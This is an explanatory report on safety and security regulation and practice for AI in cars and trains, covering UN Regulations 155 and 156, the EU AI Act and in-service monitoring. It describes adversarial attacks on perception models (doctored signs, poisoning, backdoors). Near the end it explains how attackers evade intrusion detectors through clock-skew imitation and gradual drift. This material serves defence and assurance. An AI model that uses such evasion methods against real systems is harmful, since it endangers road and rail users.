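Young and Leveson argued for analysing safety and security together. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* recounts how they treated security as a system property, like safety, and extended STPA to cover it as STPA-Sec. Accelerating past a school is unsafe whatever the cause, so one team can list the action once and then look for faults, design limits and attacks that would lead to it. That team is less likely to miss a cause than separate teams that each cover part of the problem, and it can see conflicts between safety and security in one model of the system.

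Johnson and Kelly found that the safety and security communities differ in their processes, information, language and professional philosophy. Their framework therefore keeps the two sets of activities relatively independent but synchronises them, so that each team receives the right information from the other. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper about the Chinese word that means both safety and security, summarises the framework.

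Security and safety should also be rated separately because a merged rating would need either a probability for attacks, which nobody knows, or a scale without probabilities, which would discard good data about faults. The two kinds of work also move at different speeds, since a new attack can change a security rating overnight, while a safety assessment depends on a design that stays the same long enough to test.

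Others keep the safety case but examine how attacks could defeat it, under the slogan "if it is not secure, it is not safe". Under British government guidance, a safety case is incomplete if it ignores security. PAS 11281, a British specification from 2018, takes this approach for connected vehicles and the systems around them. NCC Group (2025) notes that PAS 11281 gives specific advice on security controls but covers only threats to safety, while ISO/SAE 21434 also covers financial, operational and privacy damage. A manufacturer that relied on PAS 11281 alone could overlook the theft of an AI model.

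The joint workflow from Pavlitska and colleagues lies in between, keeping HARA and TARA as separate procedures but starting both from the same system description and comparing their results. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, so another team could reach different ones. They rate poisoning the training data as highly feasible because they consider it easy to insert images, whereas the NIST taxonomy calls poisoning difficult in practice. Their hazard table also includes deliberate attacks, which ISO 26262 leaves to security engineers. The study shows that the procedures can be combined in principle, but it can't show that a joint process finds more problems.

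For a large manufacturer, separate safety and security analyses are more practical than a single one. The two teams can agree on the system's boundaries and the list of hazards, do their own analyses, and then settle conflicts in one assurance case. This depends on the teams passing on their results, which is easy to neglect near a deadline. A small company where the same five engineers do both jobs gains less from separating the analyses and could reasonably use a single one.

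## Gaining approval and responding to attacks in service

A manufacturer can't sell a car in the EU, Japan or Great Britain until an authority has accepted its safety and security work. It then has to keep monitoring its cars, because some attacks will appear only when the cars are on the road.

### What UN Regulation 155 requires

The cybersecurity rules are in the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025). They have applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026, according to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from VicOne, which sells vehicle security.

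The manufacturer first needs a certificate for the company itself, valid for up to three years. To get it, the manufacturer shows an approval authority how it identifies, rates and treats risks, tests its vehicles, manages its suppliers and watches for attacks. These processes must cover a vehicle type from development until the last car of that type is off the road.

The manufacturer then applies for approval of each vehicle type. The authority reviews the risk assessment, protective measures and test results on paper and tests a vehicle, concentrating on the risks that the manufacturer rated high. A manufacturer that rates the doctored sign as a low risk could therefore obtain approval without anyone testing the camera with one.

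Only vehicle manufacturers can obtain this approval, as the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* explains. A company that trains a sign reader for a car maker can't get its own approval, so the car maker has to require the evidence from it by contract. A UN working group has set up a subgroup to develop approvals for components, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation.

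After approval, the manufacturer must continually monitor for threats, using data and logs from cars on the road, and report to the authority at least once a year. It must deal with threats "within a reasonable timeframe", with no set number of days. If the reporting or response is inadequate, the authority can withdraw the company certificate, and the manufacturer may then also lose its vehicle approvals.

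### Where attacks on AI fit

An annex to Regulation 155 lists the threats that every risk assessment must consider. None of the entries mentions machine learning, training data or adversarial inputs, although several describe closely related threats.

| Attack | Nearest entry in the annex | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Doctored sign | Falsifying what a sensor collects, for example with a magnet near the gearbox | The entry concerns tampering with the vehicle, and the sign isn't part of it |
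| Lidar spoofing | Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | The listed remedy is to secure systems that have remote access |
| Poisoned training data | Staff abusing their access to back-end servers, or compromised supplies | Labels and training sets don't appear |
| Stolen weights | Extraction of proprietary software | Little, since access control is the listed remedy |
| False report from another car | Malicious messages between vehicles | The remedy is to verify the sender, who may be genuine and lying |

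The manufacturer must also consider "any other relevant risk", so it can't justify leaving doctored signs out of its risk assessment by saying that they aren't on the list. It could argue instead that they belong to SOTIF, because UNECE defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components, and a strip of tape on a sign leaves every component intact. An authority could reply that the definition also protects the vehicle's functions. The second reading seems more sensible, but a manufacturer would be wise to ask its authority before relying on either.

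To counter falsified driving data, the annex suggests comparing data from different sources. This remedy suits learned models well, and the map rule applies it to speed limits.

### Updates under UN Regulation 156

UN Regulation 156 takes the same approach to software updates, requiring one certificate for the manufacturer's update process and an approval for each vehicle type. Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must identify the cars that will receive it, check that it is compatible with them and record whether it changes anything the authority approved. If it does, the manufacturer needs the authority's agreement first. The car must accept only authentic updates and, if an installation fails, return to the previous version or a safe state.

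The regulation counts digital data as software, so a new set of weights is an update even if the code stays the same. Deciding whether the update affects the approval is harder than for ordinary software. An engineer can list the functions that a code change affects, but after retraining, only new attack tests can show whether the defences still work. The manufacturer and the authority could agree in advance on the attack tests and the largest acceptable drop in the results, so they don't have to argue about each release.

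The latest version of Regulation 156 also makes a software identification number mandatory (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The number links a car's software to its approval and helps investigators work out which version the car was running.

### The automated-driving regulation

A separate UN regulation, provisionally number 185, covers automated driving systems, including those in cars without a driver. The UN's vehicle forum voted for it on 24 June 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported it as adopted, but the vote did not complete the legal process. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries on 30 July that the draft would count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them objected within six months, so it cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027.

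The regulation relies more on the company's safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on tests with fixed pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). On security, *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the security vendor AUTOCRYPT, describes the new framework as consistent with Regulations 155 and 156. The UK submitted draft provisions on security and updates in October 2025 (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2025). A UN group still had the regulation's security requirements on its agenda in April 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

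If the new regulation leaves security to Regulation 155, the gaps in the table above carry over to driverless cars. The safety case may partly close them. According to AUTOCRYPT, the system has to prevent reasonably foreseeable and preventable deaths and injuries. Researchers published the tape attack years ago, so an assessor could fairly call it foreseeable and ask for evidence.

### The EU AI Act's indirect route

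Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against attempts to alter their outputs. Where appropriate, their security measures must address poisoned training data, poisoned pretrained components, adversarial inputs and attacks on confidentiality, none of which the vehicle rules mention.

However, Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars and trains. Annex I of the Act divides product laws into two groups. Products under the laws in Section A, such as toys and lifts, have to meet the Act's requirements directly. Section B contains the laws on vehicle approval and railway interoperability, and only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk systems in products under those laws. The most important of these articles require the European Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes later rules for each sector.

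The European Union's amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), kept this arrangement. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the list of articles that apply has changed but still omits Article 15. The amendment also moved machinery into Section B. According to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must write the high-risk requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The clauses for vehicles and railways set no comparable date.

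The requirements could eventually appear in rules such as the implementing act under which the European Union approves the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. Until the Commission revises these rules, a car maker can use Article 15 as a checklist, but an authority can't refuse approval because the car fails it.

Annex III of the Act lists uses of AI that are high-risk in themselves. These include AI systems used as safety components in managing and operating road traffic, but not rail traffic. The listed systems must meet Article 15 directly from 2 December 2027, the date Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives for Annex III.

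Much now depends on what counts as a safety component. The European Union's amended text excludes systems used only for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes unrelated to safety, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. A program that forecasts congestion for a travel app would normally fall outside. A model that sets traffic signals is harder to classify, because its failure would cause queues if a separate controller prevents green signals in conflicting directions, but could cause a collision if there is no such controller.

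### The Cyber Resilience Act and NIS2

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products that contain software and connect to a device or network. It excludes products covered by the EU's safety regulation for type-approved vehicles, so a new car falls under Regulation 155 instead. It has no such exclusion for railways, so a supplier of an obstacle detector or networked signalling computer will have to design it securely, handle vulnerabilities and provide security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. Most of these duties start in December 2027. The duty to report exploited vulnerabilities started in September 2026 and also covers products already on the market, which matters for equipment that stays in use for decades. An exemption for identical spare parts lets railways keep repairing old installations.

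Under the amended AI Act, a high-risk AI system that meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This could save the maker of a roadside traffic controller a second assessment, although its declaration must still show the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The change makes little difference to an obstacle detector on a train, because Article 15 doesn't apply directly to the detector.

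NIS2, an EU directive on the security of essential services, applies to organisations rather than products. It covers railway infrastructure managers and train operators above a certain size, as well as road traffic authorities and, under lighter supervision, vehicle manufacturers. These organisations must manage risks in their own networks and supply chains and report significant incidents. An operator that buys a machine-learning model for maintenance should therefore ask how the supplier protects its training data. It is less clear whether using a poster to deceive a train's camera counts as an incident under NIS2, since the attacker has not broken into a network.

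### China, the United States and the United Kingdom

China's mandatory standard for vehicle cybersecurity, GB 44495-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. Like Regulation 155, it requires a management system, but it also specifies technical tests for the vehicle. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative at a UN meeting in January 2026 described a national rule for automated driving that is based on the UN draft but more detailed.

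The United States has no type approval. Manufacturers certify their own cars against federal safety standards, none of which deals with cybersecurity, and the regulator NHTSA can require a recall if it finds a safety defect. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) asked for comments on a parallel version of the automated-driving rules, which each country would have to adopt into its own law. NHTSA also collects crash reports on automated driving and driver assistance, and its *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) proposed extending that programme with changes. A car that misreads a doctored sign without crashing wouldn't appear in those reports.

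Great Britain applies Regulation 155 and also has the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Under the Act, a company must take responsibility for how an authorised self-driving car drives, and official inspectors can investigate incidents. The government is still writing much of the detailed regulation.

### What to record

Regulation 155 requires the manufacturer to keep enough data to analyse attempted and successful attacks. A log of network traffic wouldn't reveal a doctored road sign, so the car has to record the model's input and what the rest of the system did with its output.

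For each sign, the car should log the reading and its score, the speed limit on the map, the limit the car applied, the time and position, the model version, and the light and weather. At 200 bytes per sign and 500 signs a day, a car produces 100 kilobytes. It should store an image only if the camera and map disagree or the driver overrides the car. Five images of 50 kilobytes add 250 kilobytes, so a million cars would send about 350 gigabytes a day, which is manageable. The images can show faces and number plates, so the manufacturer should blur them, restrict access and delete the images after a fixed period. The manufacturer should also protect the log against changes, since an attacker may want to erase the evidence.

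### Telling an attack from weather or drift

Models also get worse without an attacker. One reason is drift, in which what the cameras see gradually becomes less like the training data, for instance when a country introduces a new sign design. The pattern of errors is usually the best clue to the cause.

| Cause | Where the errors occur | When they start |
|---|---|---|
| Doctored sign | At one sign, in many cars | Suddenly, and they continue in good weather |
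| Bad weather | At many signs in one region | With the weather, and they end with it |
| Drift | Wherever the new type of sign appears | Gradually, over weeks or months |
| Dirty or faulty camera | At many signs, in one car | At any time |
| Faulty update | At many signs, in cars with one model version | With the release |
| Backdoor | Wherever the trigger appears | Possibly long after the release |

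A real case may fit two rows. For example, a sun-faded sign also causes errors in many cars at the same place, so someone still has to look at the image.

Statistics can help engineers decide which images to look at. Suppose the model normally misreads one sign in 1,000, and 200 of the manufacturer's cars pass a particular sign each day. On average, that sign will be misread 0.2 times a day. Four or more misreadings would occur by chance on only about one day in 17,600, but if the manufacturer monitors a million such signs, about 57 will reach that number every day without any attack. An engineer who spends two minutes on each could check them in about two hours. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but fog can make many cars misread signs at once, so the number of signs to check would be much higher on a foggy day.

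### A doctored sign from first report to update

The numbers in this example are assumptions. A car with supervised speed control misreads a 30 sign outside a school as 80. The map has no limit for the street, so the car starts to accelerate. The driver brakes and presses a button to report the error.

The server finds three more readings of 80 at the same sign, out of about 200 passes. An engineer sees that they began on Saturday in dry weather, that two model versions make the error and that the cars read the neighbouring signs correctly. The stored images show a strip of tape on the sign. The manufacturer sends its cars a digitally signed instruction to ignore any reading above 30 on that street until the sign is repaired. It also calls the police and the road authority, who photograph the sign and remove the tape that afternoon. Removing the tape is the quickest repair, and it protects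 other manufacturers' cars too.

On Tuesday, engineers put copies of the tape on ten other signs at a test track, and the production camera misreads four of them. The weakness is in the model, so cleaning one sign isn't enough. The manufacturer extends the restriction to the whole fleet, so cars no longer speed up in response to a sign unless the map supports it. Drivers lose some convenience on roads with no mapped limit. The security team had estimated that the attack would take an expert months. It now rates the feasibility as high and raises the risk value from 2 to 5. The manufacturer informs the approval authority and the camera's supplier.

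Retraining a model after an attack takes several weeks. Engineers keep images of a doctored sign out of the training set until two people have labelled them separately, because an attacker chose what those images show. They then repeat the attack tests, check whether the update needs an extension of the approval, and release it in stages.

A month later, 50,000 of the million cars still have the old model, so the manufacturer lifts the restriction only for cars that report the new version number. It closes the case once the tape attack fails in track tests, the error rate in service is back to normal and the risk assessment includes the new attack.

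In the EU, different events in cars and trains trigger different duties to report.

| Event | Whom to tell | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Cars misread doctored signs | The approval authority | In the yearly report or sooner if relevant, and immediately if the cars present a serious risk |
| An intruder disrupts a railway's control centre | The national cybersecurity authority or response team, under NIS2 | A warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report a month after that |
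| Attackers exploit a flaw in a railway product | The national response team and ENISA, under the Cyber Resilience Act | The same for the first two steps, with a final report 14 days after a fix is available |
| Driver-monitoring video leaks | The data protection authority | 72 hours |

One attack can fall into several rows of the table. If the intruder in the control centre also copies station video, the operator has to report to two authorities.

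### Evading an intrusion detector

Manufacturers also monitor the networks inside the car, often with a detector that learns what normal traffic looks like and flags anything else. It can detect previously unknown attacks, but an attacker who knows what it measures can evade it by imitating normal traffic.

Sagong, Ying and colleagues showed in *Cloaking the Clock* (2018) that an attacker can evade detectors that rely on message timing. Every computer's clock runs slightly fast or slow, and some detectors estimate this error from the arrival times of regular messages. If another computer starts to send the messages, the timing changes and the detector raises an alarm. But if the genuine computer sends a message every 100.01 milliseconds and the attacker's clock would produce one every 100.03, the attacker only has to shorten each interval by 0.02 milliseconds. The researchers tried the method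 on a test network and in a real car, against a leading detector of the time and one they had built, and it evaded both every time.

The attacker already controlled a computer on the network, and the detectors fitted a simple timing model rather than a neural network. But the experiment exposes a general weakness, because the detectors measured only messages whose timing the attacker could control, not the clock itself.

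An attacker can also mislead a detector that keeps learning in service by changing the interval between messages gradually. Suppose the detector accepts any interval within 5 per cent of the recent average. An attacker who increases the interval by 4 per cent a week, letting the average catch up each time, can double it in 18 weeks without triggering an alarm. The manufacturer should set some limits that the detector can't change, and test the detector against attackers who know how it works. It should also authenticate the messages, so that the detector isn't the only protection.

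### What the incident figures count

Upstream Security, a company that sells monitoring services to car makers, counted 409 publicly reported cyber incidents in the automotive and mobility sector in 2024, up from 295 in 2023. The company benefits if manufacturers worry about such figures, and the increase may partly reflect more reporting. Besides attacks on vehicles, the count includes data breaches and ransomware at manufacturers, suppliers and service companies, where the attackers want money or customer records.

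ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, found in its 2023 study of the transport sector that ransomware had become the most prominent threat. It had received no reliable information on a cyberattack that affected transport safety. One of the best-known recent railway disruptions required no AI. In August 2023, someone in Poland stopped about 20 trains by transmitting an unencrypted radio stop signal.

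None of these figures measures how often people attack the AI in cars and trains. Researchers have fooled production cars, but there appears to be no public record of a criminal causing a crash that way. Such a crash would probably be missing from the figures if it looked like an ordinary perception error. Manufacturers could improve the data by reporting confirmed adversarial inputs separately from network intrusions and unexplained misreadings.
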